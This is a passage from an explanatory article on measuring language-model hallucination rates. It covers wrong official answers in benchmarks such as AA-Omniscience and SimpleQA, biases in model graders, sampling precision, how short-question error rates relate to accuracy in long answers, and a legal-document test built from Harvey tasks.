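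Choosing famous findings may also make progress look faster than it is, because developers know about them and can train their models to avoid the most embarrassing mistakes. Miscounting letters and inventing references were obvious targets because both were notorious, while errors that nobody has publicised may last longer.

### Sources of error in the tests

Errors in the test itself matter more when a model makes few mistakes. Suppose 2% of a test's official answers are wrong. A model that knew every fact would score 98%, and the other 2% of its answers would be marked incorrect. Its hallucination rate would be 100% by the AA-Omniscience formula. Artificial Analysis found erroneous questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience, and some of SimpleQA's official answers are also wrong.

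Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) explains that the company also corrected two official answers in AA-LCR-25, a separate test on long documents, and at the same time changed the language model that grades the answers. The company warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. A small rise or fall between two versions of a test may therefore have nothing to do with the models being tested.

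Researchers often use a language model to grade free-text answers because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Such a grader may be biased. In the study by Queen and Zou, models' preference for their own output was one of the three findings that had grown stronger, while their preference for longer answers had weakened but not disappeared. Short factual answers leave less room for either bias, but the grader must still distinguish partial answers from incorrect ones. On AA-Omniscience, changing the grade of the same vague answer from "incorrect" to "partial" lowers the hallucination rate.

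Random error is a smaller problem, at least for tests of this size. With 3,000 questions, a rate like Carbon's 11% should be accurate to within about two percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish Carbon at its high setting from Argon, but not to rank Argon against Carbon at its medium setting, because both have a rate of 4%.

Error rates on short questions are also a limited guide to accuracy in long answers. If a biography makes 20 claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the biography has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. But Chakrabarti found that false claims tend to follow one another, so more than 36% of biographies should be entirely correct, and the faulty ones should contain several errors each. A long answer can also consist mostly of facts the model is likely to get right, while a test question requires one particular fact.

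Some newer tests examine longer work directly. Artificial Analysis runs one with 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Three judges grade each document, and the current version of the test also compares the document with the source material. A document with a significant hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.
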